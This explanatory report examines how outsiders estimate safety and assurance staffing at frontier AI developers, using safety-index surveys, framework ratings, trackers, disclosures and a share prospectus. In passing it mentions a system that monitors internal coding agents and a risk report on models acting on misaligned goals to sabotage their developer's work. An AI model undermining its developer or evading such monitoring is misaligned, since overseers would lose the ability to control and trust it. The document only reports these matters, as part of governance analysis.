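# Estimating safety and assurance staffing at frontier AI developers from public evidence

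## What is being estimated, and why do outsiders have to estimate it?

A frontier developer is a company that builds general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level available. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Each employs some people to make its models safe and some to find out whether they are safe. Regulators, investors and researchers have reason to ask how large those groups are, but there is no standard published count.

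The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, asked AI companies directly for staffing figures in a survey for its twice-yearly report card, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). It asked them to list their teams working mainly on technical safety research, describe what each team does, and give each team's approximate number of technical staff, counting every person once. Five of the nine companies in the index returned the survey. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, which was "10+". OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, Anthropic four teams "and more", and Meta two, all without staff numbers.

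So outsiders estimate staffing from job adverts, departures, published research and pledges of computing power. Their estimates depend first on whom they decide to count.

### Which work counts as safety work

Companies use the word "safety" for at least five kinds of work. Alignment researchers try to get models to do what their developers intend, and interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities, while red-teamers attack a model as a hostile user would. Safeguards teams build the filters and monitoring that stop abuse. Security staff protect the models from theft. Risk managers and internal auditors deal with who may approve a release, what evidence they need, and whether anybody followed the rules.

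Safety research means research on making AI systems behave safely, such as alignment and interpretability. Assurance work produces or checks evidence that a system is acceptably safe. The two overlap, and much of what companies call safety fits neither definition.

| Kind of work | Example job | Does it produce or check safety evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability research | Researcher who traces what inside a model leads it to give deceptive answers | Sometimes, when others use the findings to judge a particular model |
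| Dangerous-capability evaluations and red-teaming | Engineer who tests whether a model can break into a computer network unaided | Yes, it produces evidence |
| Safeguards and abuse prevention | Engineer who trains the classifier, a filter that blocks harmful requests | Partly, when the team measures how often the filter fails |
| Security | Engineer who controls access to the files that make up a model | Partly, when the team tests its own defences |
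| Risk governance and internal audit | Auditor who checks whether a release followed the company's own policy | Yes, it mostly checks evidence that others produced |

Z.ai's figure is hard to use under this sorting. The company described the team's work as immediate product safety, including safety classifiers and the prevention of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's rules). The survey's only number therefore covers a team that mostly builds protections, and how much of its time goes into testing them is unknown. A total from OpenAI would have been hard to use for a different reason, because its list includes both interpretability and dangerous-capability evaluations. The Future of Life Institute invited that mixture by giving both as examples of technical safety research in its question.

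Safety work also overlaps with capabilities work, which is research and engineering meant mainly to make models more able, faster or cheaper. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's judgements of a model's answers to steer its later behaviour, can make a model both less harmful and more useful to customers. The institute's survey classifies it as product safety. A sceptic could classify the same engineers as capabilities staff, and their job titles wouldn't show which classification is right.

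The border between safety research and assurance also shifts as models improve. Developers increasingly discuss safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes the three arguments on which safety cases for frontier models typically rely: the model lacks dangerous capabilities, safeguards would prevent harm even if it had them, or the model is unlikely to attempt harm. While a model is too weak to be dangerous, evaluators can supply most of the evidence. Once it is strong enough, the company has to rely on its safeguards or the model's dispositions, so safeguards engineers and alignment researchers also produce safety evidence and could be counted as assurance staff without changing jobs.

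### Where assurance staff sit in a company

Risk managers in finance, aviation and other industries use the three lines model to divide responsibilities. The first line is the managers and operational staff who own a risk because their daily work creates it. The second line is the specialists who advise and challenge them. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of both and reports to the board, so that management cannot easily suppress bad news. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the professional body that publishes the best-known version, issued its latest revision on 8 July 2026, according to its *Statements of Position* (2026). According to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026), the core structure is unchanged. Internal auditors still may not take on management responsibility or make management's decisions.

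*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) describes how the model would look inside an AI company. Its sample organisation chart puts research teams in the first line with product teams, and gives the head of alignment as an example of a research manager. The second line holds a risk management team under a chief risk officer and a legal and compliance team under a chief compliance officer. A chief audit executive runs the third line.

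A count of researchers alone therefore covers only a single line. It leaves out the compliance lawyer who compares a planned release with the company's commitments, the risk manager who questions an evaluator's conclusions, and the auditor who checks whether the risk manager did so. All of them may be doing assurance work, but they may be hard to recognise from outside because much of this work does not require a background in AI research. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes audits of the model, of the systems around it and of the company's governance. Auditing a model takes scarce AI safety specialists. Ordinary IT and security audit skills transfer well to the surrounding systems, such as access controls, logging and incident response, and governance audits can use established methods. A search for alignment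 researchers on a professional networking site would not find the people who audit those systems or the company's governance.

An organisation chart would be of limited help. The Chartered IIA, the internal auditors' body in the UK and Ireland, stresses in *New lines* that the three lines model concerns roles and relationships, not structure. Its *Explained* adds that the first two lines may blend in some sectors. Schuett gives the example of lawyers, who belong to the first line if they are responsible for making the company comply and to the second if they only give opinions. Some of the relevant people also don't work for a developer. Gomez and colleagues point out that a company can outsource some or all of its internal audit, and that developers already commission model evaluations from outside organisations such as METR and Apollo Research.

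A research headcount may not miss many people in practice, but the number is uncertain. From public information in 2023, Schuett found that medium-sized AI labs, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, usually had no internal audit team and no dedicated risk management team, although OpenAI had just set up its Preparedness team. Big technology companies had internal auditors, but they often neglected the risks that AI poses to society. Newer evidence supports the same conclusion, but only indirectly. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers' safety frameworks, the published policies on how a developer identifies, assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Seven scored 0% on involving internal audit. These scores cover only the documents, and a company may well employ auditors whom its framework doesn't mention.

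### How a count becomes a share

Headcount is the number of people, while full-time equivalent (FTE) is the amount of working time, where one FTE is one full-time worker or several part-timers whose hours add up to one. The two differ when safety is only part of someone's job. Suppose a company has 15 full-time evaluators, and ten product engineers who each spend one day a week on red-teaming. Then 25 people do some testing, but their testing time adds up to 17 FTE. The Future of Life Institute's rule assigns each person to a primary team, so it would count only the 15 evaluators.

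The safety share is the number of safety and assurance staff divided by either all staff or all technical staff. A hypothetical company has 1,000 full-time employees, 500 of them researchers and engineers. It has 30 people in alignment and interpretability, 15 in evaluations and red-teaming, 40 in safeguards (25 of them technical), 25 in security (all technical), and 10 in risk governance and internal audit (none technical).

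| Who counts | People | Share of all 1,000 staff | Technical people | Share of 500 technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance only: evaluations, red-teaming, governance, audit | 25 | 2.5% | 15 | 3.0% |
| Safety research only: alignment, interpretability | 30 | 3.0% | 30 | 6.0% |
| Safety research and assurance | 55 | 5.5% | 45 | 9.0% |
| All five kinds of work | 120 | 12.0% | 95 | 19.0% |

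The same company could honestly report 2.5% or 19% on the same day. Using only technical staff as the denominator raises the share in every row, because it excludes half the staff while most of the safety people remain in the numerator. It also excludes all ten governance and audit staff from the numerator. Dividing all 120 people by 500 gives 24%, which is wrong because the numerator then includes people the denominator excludes.

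These figures all measure a stock, the number of people in post at one moment. Job adverts and resignations are evidence of a flow, the number of people joining or leaving over a period. To work out the current stock from flows, an outsider needs the starting stock and both flows, but usually has only fragments of them. Suppose the invented company starts the year with 55 safety research and assurance staff, loses 15 and hires 20. The 15 departures might look like an exodus in the press, even though the stock has grown to 60. But if total staff grew from 1,000 to 1,300 over the same year, the safety share fell from 5.5% to 4.6%. People on either side of an argument about the company's priorities can therefore choose the figure that supports their case.

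### What staffing can and cannot indicate

Staff, like money and computing power, are an input to safety work. A result would be finding a dangerous flaw before release, or holding back a release because of it.

Staff numbers are an input, but they still carry some information because they limit how much checking people can do by hand. The work also has to be repeated. Gomez and colleagues cite an interval of roughly 110 days between major model releases and warn that assurance about a model's behaviour degrades quickly as attackers find new methods. Fifteen full-time evaluators would have about 235 person-weeks between releases to cover every dangerous capability and every retest. A figure near zero is probably the most informative, since a company with nobody in a function must outsource the work, automate it or go without. For instance, the Future of Life Institute reports no evidence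 of a meaningful safety team at xAI, though xAI did not return the survey and may have staff whom outsiders cannot see.

Headcount is becoming a less reliable measure even of capacity. OpenAI told the institute that it monitors its internal coding agents with a system, built on one of its most advanced reasoning models, that reads the agents' full conversations and raises alerts. A company that used human reviewers for the same job would need far more safety staff.

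Staff numbers alone don't show how much authority safety staff have. The same index recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override its Safety Advisory Group, and finds it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. Doubling the number of evaluators at either company would not fix these problems.

Skill and independence are a separate difficulty, one that older industries have also faced. Schuett collects several criticisms of the three lines model from banking: risk specialists were too close to the people pursuing profits, lacked the expertise to challenge them, and sometimes did not realise that they saw only what the first line chose to show them. Another criticism is that several layers of checkers can create a false sense of security, because each assumes that somebody else is in charge. Schuett found no high-quality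 studies of whether the model reduces risk. The evidence on internal audit is somewhat better, but it includes work such as a survey of 37 chief audit executives in Germany, in which managers of audited units *perceived* a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited ones. If established industries cannot show how much an extra auditor improves safety, a headcount at an AI company probably cannot show it either.

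Three outside trackers regularly collect and score evidence on what developers do about safety. AI Lab Watch gives companies an overall percentage for a broad range of safety practices. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study by Stelling and colleagues, rates how fully developers' published safety frameworks commit them to established risk management practices. The Future of Life Institute has seven experts grade nine companies from A to F on the evidence for 37 indicators, which do not include staff numbers.

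## What do the three main trackers measure?

All three trackers mainly score companies on what they write and what outsiders can see them do. None publishes an audited headcount. Staffing affects the scores in a few places, usually because a company has described a team or published that team's work.

### AI Lab Watch

Zach Stein-Perlman launched the AI Lab Watch scorecard in 2024 because he worried that future AI systems could cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Stein-Perlman (2025) lists actions that companies could take to improve safety, collects public information on what they are doing, and groups the criteria into categories. The weighted category scores produce an overall percentage for each company.

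One category covers planning. Stein-Perlman thinks companies should plan for the possibility that dangerous capabilities appear soon and that safety isn't easy. In July 2025 Google DeepMind scored 26% for planning, Anthropic 14% and Microsoft 1%, while OpenAI, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek scored 0%. We can infer very little about staffing from these scores. A company can employ many safety researchers without publishing a credible plan, and a few people can write a good one, so OpenAI's 0% is not evidence that it had fewer safety staff than Google DeepMind.

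The site's record of technical safety research is probably the part closest to staffing, because research takes people to do it. The Future of Life Institute still uses that record as evidence in its index. But a list of publications leaves out work that a company keeps private, and it gives one entry to each paper, whether the paper took one researcher or ten people working for a year. Stein-Perlman also kept a separate list of companies' commitments. A pledge of staff or computing power would belong on that list, but recording the pledge doesn't show how much the company later provided.

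Stein-Perlman last updated the site on 15 September 2025, so its scores don't reflect later changes. Stelling and colleagues quote its overall scores for Google DeepMind (20%) and Meta (5%).

### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, accepts a narrower range of evidence. For its first ratings, in 2024, it considered all the documents companies had published, including research papers. Stelling and colleagues then restricted their study to safety frameworks. They reasoned that a framework is a formal commitment, while a paper may describe something the company did once. They also reasoned that counting every publication could favour larger companies.

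The study covers the twelve companies that promised a framework at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit and then published one. The researchers considered only five of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) to be leaders in model capabilities. The rest include Cohere, NVIDIA and the South Korean company Naver. A median for all twelve therefore describes frontier developers poorly.

The researchers scored each framework on 65 criteria, which they derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The possible scores were 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100%. A criterion that the framework never mentions gets 0%, decent information with important gaps gets 50%, and the highest possible standard gets 100%. Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency. The researchers then took weighted averages, with four areas each counting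 for a quarter of the total: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance.

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and OpenAI was second at 33%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 51%, the score a company would get by matching the best existing framework on every criterion. At least one company has already made each of the promises behind that score, so companies could evidently promise much more than they do.

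Four criteria come closest to staffing. The table gives their share of the overall score and the best result on each.

| Criterion | What SaferAI looks for | Share of overall score | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive risk officer with sufficient resources | A manager who oversees risk management without owning the risks, and who has the staff to do the job | 0.8% | Anthropic, 75% |
| Central risk function | A team that coordinates all risk management | 0.8% | NVIDIA, 50% |
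| Internal audit | An independent body with the power to review risks and controls | 2.5% | Microsoft, 50% |
| Resources for internal red-teaming | Enough people, time and model access to look for risks that nobody has listed in advance | 2.5% | 0% for all five companies in July 2025 |

Each criterion's share of the overall score comes from multiplying the weights. Risk governance is 25% of the total, a group of criteria on advising and challenging management is 20% of risk governance, and the risk officer is one of six equal criteria in that group, so its share is 0.25 × 0.20 × 0.167, or about 0.8%. The red-teaming weight and scores are from an earlier round of SaferAI's ratings, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025). The four criteria together make up less than 7% of the overall score, and even these concern what the framework says, so a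 company that doubled its safety staff without changing its framework would not raise its score.

Anthropic's 75% for a risk officer shows how a written promise can earn a score. SaferAI's criterion requires the officer to have the relevant staffing. Anthropic's policy created a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties included overseeing the policy's implementation and "the allocation of sufficient resources". Making someone responsible for adequate resources is worthwhile, but the wording gives no headcount or budget, so a reader can't tell how many staff the officer has. SaferAI also couldn't tell whether the role was first-line or second-line in the three lines model.

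The other leading scores are based on similarly thin wording. NVIDIA got 50% for a central risk function because it mentions "teams tasked with risk management" that have the authority and expertise to intervene, though it doesn't specify their roles. Microsoft's score on internal audit is based on a statement that its framework is subject to the company's wider governance procedures, including internal audit. Stelling and colleagues could not establish whether Microsoft's auditors would examine the AI risks or only check whether staff had followed procedure.

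A low score is equally weak evidence that a company lacks the staff, for red-teaming as well as internal audit. In 2022 Anthropic published research on open-ended red-teaming, the search for risks that are not already on a list. The SaferAI researchers were unsure whether to credit work like this when it doesn't appear in the current framework, because it might have been a discontinued experiment. The first version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, had a dedicated workstream for finding new categories of risk, which later versions dropped. The documents don't show whether OpenAI moved the people to other work or only stopped describing the workstream.

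A company's scores can also change when it rewords its commitments. SaferAI gives less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". In February 2025 xAI committed to having external red teams test its safeguards. The August version of that commitment said only that xAI "may" give vetted red teams unredacted versions of its publications, and its scores for outside checking fell. The change matters because outsiders can no longer hold xAI to the stronger promise, but the scores would have fallen even if xAI had hired more testers that summer.

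Stelling and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They warn that a company may do more than it discloses or less than it promises. They cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing a model's abilities and tests) despite having committed to share evaluation results. They also say that they can check whether a framework describes a process but not whether the process is any good, and that other evaluators could reasonably score the same passage differently.

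The upper levels of SaferAI's scale describe implementation as "thorough" or "exemplary", although the researchers saw only frameworks. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that 100% meant a company had implemented measures in an exemplary fashion. A reader could easily conclude that SaferAI had inspected the measures.

SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that then came third with 24%. The researchers disclose this, but it is still a conflict of interest. They also report internal audit scores inconsistently, giving G42 10%, 25% and 50% in different parts of the study, and Microsoft both 50% and 75%. These inconsistencies have little effect on the overall score, because a 40-point difference in internal audit changes it by only one point. They matter more to anyone using the internal audit score alone as a sign of staffing.

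The study is also becoming outdated. It assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, and version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026, after the assessment had closed. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the percentages given here describe the earlier frameworks and are not current ratings.

### The AI Safety Index

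The Future of Life Institute considers a much wider range of evidence. For its Summer 2026 edition, staff gathered company documents, research papers, test results, news reports and survey answers up to 3 June 2026. They sorted this material under 37 indicators and sent it to seven outside experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng and the governance researcher Robert Trager. The indicators cover six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

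Reviewers gave each company one letter grade for each domain they assessed, but not every reviewer assessed every domain. The institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain, so reviewers decided how much each one counted. The institute then averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, and averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

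| Company | Overall grade | Score | Existential safety | Returned the survey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | No |

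(The institute's text gives OpenAI a C+ for the same 2.28.)

The two indicators closest to investment are in the existential safety domain, which concerns extreme risks from future systems. The first, technical AI safety research, tracks whether companies publish work in areas such as interpretability and dangerous-capability evaluations. The second covers support for external research through mentoring, funding, model access and collaboration. If a reviewer weighted the domain's four indicators equally, these two would account for about 8% of the overall score. The true figure is unknown because reviewers chose their own weights and the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

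These two indicators seem to have separated the leaders from the rest. Reviewers found that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no explicit safety strategy, and the institute says the three scored higher only because of their stronger records in research and in supporting outsiders. That is reasonable evidence that they spend more on safety research than, say, Mistral, but not evidence about safety share, since neither indicator measures research relative to company size. A large company could publish more safety papers than a small one while devoting a smaller fraction of its staff to the work.

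Risk assessment is the more relevant domain for assurance work. The institute asks reviewers to consider the assessments companies have carried out on their current flagship models, not their promises, so this domain is quite different from SaferAI's ratings. The domain's indicators include dangerous-capability evaluations, testing by outsiders before release, and bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+. No company had tested its flagship model in a human uplift trial, which is a controlled experiment on how much a model helps people cause serious harm. Almost none had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations.

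Those gaps may reflect a shortage of evaluators, but a company could also have plenty of evaluators and decide that uplift trials are too slow to run before a release. A company can also arrange extensive outside testing with few in-house staff. Reviewers praised OpenAI for its broad coverage of risks, and part of the credit goes to external testers, whom OpenAI pays but does not employ.

No indicator counts staff, but reviewers sometimes considered staffing when grading. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published safety framework, but reviewers slightly raised their grades in the safety frameworks domain because both have dedicated safety teams. Both received a D-, while DeepSeek and Mistral, which have no framework either, received an F. This is the clearest case of staffing affecting a grade in the Index. Reviewers gave credit for having a team, and the institute does not say how large a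 team has to be to count. Z.ai gave a rough number in the survey, and Alibaba Cloud did not return it.

A company can also improve its grade by publishing more. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) suggested ways for companies to raise their scores "with relatively modest effort". Among other things, it recommended that Anthropic publish its full whistleblowing policy. Anthropic had done so by the 2026 edition, in which its B for governance and accountability was the highest grade in that domain. Publishing the policy was useful to employees and outsiders, but it probably required no additional safety staff.

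The institute says that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. Because companies control what they disclose, the institute finds it hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. It also designed the indicators around the available evidence, leaving out, for example, spending on security to protect model weights (the files that make up a trained model) because companies rarely disclose it. Companies also rarely disclose staff numbers, which may be why the institute asks about them in its survey but has no indicator for them.

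A company's grade can also change between editions without any change in its safety staffing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) used evidence up to 8 November 2025, about seven months before the cut-off for the Summer 2026 edition. Between the two, xAI fell from a D to an F. In that time the institute also added indicators on major safety incidents and military use, and Trager joined the panel. Reviewers also criticised xAI over reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to generate sexual images of children on a large scale. Any of these could have lowered xAI's grade.

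### What can a company's silence show?

The Future of Life Institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI and recommended that the company build a substantial one. xAI had not answered the survey's question about its teams. The company is now called SpaceXAI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*.

The recommendation goes further than the finding. Advising a company to build a team assumes that it lacks one, but the finding is only that outsiders have seen no sign of one. The word "meaningful" also makes the claim harder to test. If xAI announced that it employed six safety researchers, the institute and xAI could still disagree about whether the claim had been right.

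Some evidence in the Index suggests that at least some people at xAI do safety work. Reviewers gave the company a D- for risk assessment, above the F that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral received. They found "gaping holes" in its evaluations, including a lack of data on whether its models can do AI research, but someone must have carried out the evaluations that do exist. Those people might be full-time evaluators, which would mean xAI has a team of some kind. They might also be contractors, or product engineers who test models between other tasks, in which case xAI may have assurance work without a team.

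The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) includes SaferAI's scores from July 2025. xAI got 75% for naming an owner for each of its key risks, the highest score among the five companies listed, but 0% for having an executive risk officer. On paper, xAI had made people responsible for risks but had nobody senior to oversee how they managed them. These scores can't be converted into a number of staff, because being a risk owner may be a small part of someone's job.

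xAI's unanswered survey is evidence that it has no safety team only to the extent that companies without one ignore such surveys more often than companies with one. Suppose, for illustration, that an observer initially thinks xAI is equally likely to have a team or not. If companies without a team ignore the survey 80% of the time and companies with one ignore it 40% of the time, the lack of a response raises the probability that xAI has no team from 50% to 67%. If companies with a team instead ignore it 70% of the time, because lawyers object or staff don't have time for 35 questions, the probability rises only to 53%.

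The 2026 results give some idea of which assumption is more realistic. The five highest-ranked companies all returned the survey and the four lowest-ranked did not. Part of this link between silence and poor grades comes from the method, because answering the survey is itself one of the Index's indicators and answers give reviewers more evidence to credit. Alibaba Cloud did not respond, but reviewers still recognised that it had a safety team, so a company's silence does not show that it has none.

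xAI's own history makes its silence a little more informative than Alibaba Cloud's. It had answered the survey in the two previous rounds, so it knew about the Index and had been willing to take part. Something changed between late 2025 and the spring of 2026. The company may have lost the people who used to answer, or had less to report than before. It may equally have decided that a report card which had just given it a D was not worth the trouble. The first two explanations would suggest a weaker safety operation, and the third would suggest nothing about staffing at all.

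The lack of public traces is probably better evidence than the unanswered survey. A safety team of any size usually leaves traces such as papers, named authors or detailed model cards, and the institute's staff searched for them in the same way for every company. This evidence is weaker for xAI than it would be for Anthropic, which publishes a lot. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, so it might well have safety staff whose work never becomes public.

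It is fair to say that in June 2026 outsiders knew of no substantial safety team at xAI, and that the company had passed up an easy chance to correct them. That is a good reason for a regulator or an investor to ask xAI about its safety staff. Claiming that xAI has no safety staff, or fewer than Mistral, or fewer than it had in 2025, would require other evidence, such as employee testimony or a figure from the company.

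## What do companies disclose, and what must they disclose?

xAI did once give outsiders a figure. In the summer of 2025 it told the Future of Life Institute that it had three people in a team it called "AI Safety Engineer" and one in a team it called "Product Safety". No other company has answered the institute's staffing question so exactly. Most developers name their teams and leave out the numbers, and the main laws and codes on frontier AI don't appear to oblige them to do more.

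### The staffing question in three surveys

The institute has asked its staffing question in almost the same words in three rounds. It asks companies for team sizes and asks them to separate immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks, from longer-term research.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 3 in one team, 1 in another | Apparently blank | No survey returned |
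| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | "Company confidential" | 20 to 30 across three teams | "10+" in one team |
| OpenAI | "Multiple teams", no number | Seven subteams and projects, no number | Eight subteams and projects, no number |
| Anthropic | No survey returned | Four teams "and more", no number | Four teams "and more", no number |
| Google DeepMind | No survey returned | Apparently blank | Apparently blank |
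| Meta | No survey returned | No survey returned | Two teams, no number |

(DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have never returned the survey.)

Companies returned 13 surveys over the three rounds. Only three surveys contained a staff number, all from xAI or Z.ai, which get poor grades in the Index. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which get the highest grades, returned seven surveys between them, and none contained a staff number.

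A company's failure to report the size of its safety team is weak evidence that the team is small. In the instructions for its winter 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute told companies that they could skip any question that was difficult or inconvenient to answer. It also asked them not to share confidential information, because it planned to publish every response in full. A company that competes for the same few hundred researchers as its rivals might not want them to know its team sizes, even if its teams are large. Zhipu gave confidentiality as its reason for not reporting a number in summer 2025.

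xAI's answer needs some care too. Its team of three worked on both forward-looking research and practical protections such as safety classifiers, so fewer than three FTE went into the research. The figure is consistent with the institute's later finding that xAI had no "meaningful" safety team, but it was about a year old by then. xAI has not given the institute a number since, and it may have hired 20 safety researchers in the meantime, or lost all four.

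Z.ai is the only company that gave a number in two rounds, but the numbers cover different teams, so the lower second number doesn't necessarily mean that its safety staff shrank. In winter 2025 it reported 20 to 30 technical staff across an evaluation team, a safety team and a post-training team. The following summer it reported "10+" for a single Safety Center. Post-training is the further training a model receives after its initial training, and much of it is capabilities work, since it makes the model better at following instructions and solving problems. Z.ai declined to describe what its three teams did, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 20 to 30 people worked on safety.

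Suppose Z.ai had six people in evaluation, nine in safety and ten in post-training in late 2025, and reported about 25. If it then hired three more people for the safety team, renamed it the Safety Center and listed no other team, it would have 12 people to report and could fairly write "10+". The reported figure would have fallen by more than half while the safety team grew by a third. The same figures could equally follow a cut in safety staff. "10+" is also only a lower limit, so the true number could be 11 or 29. A chart of 25 and 10 would therefore show a change in which teams were listed, and perhaps also a change in staffing.

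OpenAI's lists have a milder version of the same problem. Between winter 2025 and summer 2026, its list grew from seven items to eight with the addition of Preparedness. OpenAI had set up a Preparedness team in 2023, so the longer list isn't evidence of a new team. OpenAI also describes the items as a mix of "subteams and projects", and a project might occupy one researcher for a few months.

The published answers contain at least one apparent mistake. Just before the staffing question, the Future of Life Institute asks whether a company released the same version of its flagship model that it had tested. In the 2026 edition, the answer in OpenAI's column is about "3.1 Pro" and the developer's "FSF reports". Gemini 3.1 Pro is a Google model, and the FSF is Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The same text appears in Google DeepMind's column, so someone probably pasted it twice. OpenAI's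 staffing answer looks genuine, since it names two OpenAI managers, Johannes Heidecke and Mia Glaese, and closely matches the previous round. But a similar mistake could have deleted an answer, which is a reason not to treat Google DeepMind's blank as a refusal.

Other survey answers give some indirect evidence about staff. In the summer 2025 survey, Zhipu kept its team sizes confidential but reported an emergency plan with a named incident commander and a 24-hour duty roster. Keeping one person at a desk around the clock takes at least 4.2 FTE, since a week has 168 hours and a full-time job fills about 40 of them. But if the people on the roster only have to answer a phone, a few engineers with other jobs could cover it. OpenAI described a similar arrangement, with on-call rotations across several functions. Such answers help establish that somebody does the work, particularly at a company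 that publishes little, but they can't be used to work out a headcount.

### What companies volunteer elsewhere

Microsoft has come closer than most companies to publishing a usable figure. In 2023 its president, Brad Smith, wrote that nearly 350 people there worked on responsible AI, more than a third of them full time. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) put the total at more than 400, more than half of them full time.

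The FTE total depends heavily on the part-timers' hours. If exactly half of 400 people work on responsible AI full time and the others spend one day a week on it, the total is 240 FTE. If the others spend four days a week, the total is 360. The two announcements also suggest that the full-time group grew much faster than the total headcount. "Responsible AI" at Microsoft covers fairness, privacy and many other topics as well as severe risks from frontier models. Because the company didn't say how many of the 400 evaluate or red-team such models, readers can't classify the whole group as either assurance or safety research staff.

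Google DeepMind has published growth rates for its AGI safety and alignment team without a starting headcount. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) In an August 2024 post summarizing the team's recent work, three of the company's safety leaders, Rohin Shah, Seb Farquhar and Anca Dragan, said that the team had grown by 39% in the previous year and by 37% so far that year. The team had therefore nearly doubled (1.39 × 1.37 ≈ 1.9), but it could have grown from 10 people to 19 or from 50 to 95. The post also described the team's main areas of work, so outsiders know more about Google DeepMind's safety work than the blank cells in the Index suggest.

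In 2021, Meta, then called Facebook, said that 40,000 people worked there on safety and security. That is ten thousand times the figure xAI gave in 2025, but Meta's total included people who reviewed posts on its social networks, so the two can't be meaningfully compared. An automated search for "safety staff" would find both numbers.

Developers also publish risk reports, which present evidence on the dangers of a particular model and the measures against them. Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for example, covers the risk that its models might act on misaligned goals and undermine the company's own work. An internal stress-testing team and METR both reviewed the report. A document like this is good evidence that a company does assurance work and that someone other than the main authors has challenged it, but, like a list of publications, it reveals little about how many people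 did the work.

### Anthropic's share prospectus

Companies that sell shares to the public must be more exact about some things. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files in the United States before it first sells shares on a stock exchange, is dated 26 October. As its cover page states, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, does not vouch for the filing's accuracy. The figures still deserve more trust than those in a blog post, because investors can sue the company, its directors and its underwriters over material misstatements.

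The filing gives a good figure for Anthropic's total staff. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), the company had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024. The SEC requires companies to describe their human capital where it is material, including the number of employees and any measures they use to manage them. It does not require a breakdown by function, though companies can add one. EconoTimes describes its figures as companywide and mentions no separate count for safety.

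A reliable total is still useful because it is the denominator of the safety share. One percent of Anthropic's workforce in September 2026 was 53 people. Suppose an outsider had counted 200 safety staff that month, with a possible error of 50 either way. The safety share would be between 2.8% and 4.7% of all staff, with nearly all the uncertainty coming from the safety count. The total for technical staff alone remains unknown, so an outsider still can't calculate safety staff as a share of technical staff.

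Anthropic has grown so quickly that dividing a safety headcount from one year by a company total from another can give a misleading share. The same 200 people would have made up 21% of its workforce at the end of 2024. This mistake is easy to make because estimates of safety staff often circulate for a year or more.

The filing also gives spending figures. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports operating expenses of about $17 billion for the first half of 2026, including $8.95 billion for computing and infrastructure, $3.15 billion for personnel, and $3.17 billion for sales, marketing and partnerships. That leaves roughly $1.7 billion for everything else.

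None of these amounts shows safety spending separately. An alignment researcher's salary would presumably fall under personnel, and the cost of running their experiments under computing. A fee to an outside evaluator might appear in the remainder. An outsider can't even separate capabilities work from the rest, because the personnel line combines the pay of people who train models with that of lawyers and accountants.

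A separate line for safety staff pay would be hard to convert into a number of people, because shares cost more in the accounts when the company grants them at a higher valuation. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's personnel expenses rose by 486% from a year earlier. The company attributed $1.9 billion of the increase to pay in shares and $510 million to pay in cash, and linked both to its growing headcount. If Anthropic reported that its spending on safety staff had doubled, readers would need to know how much of the increase came from new people and how much from more valuable shares.

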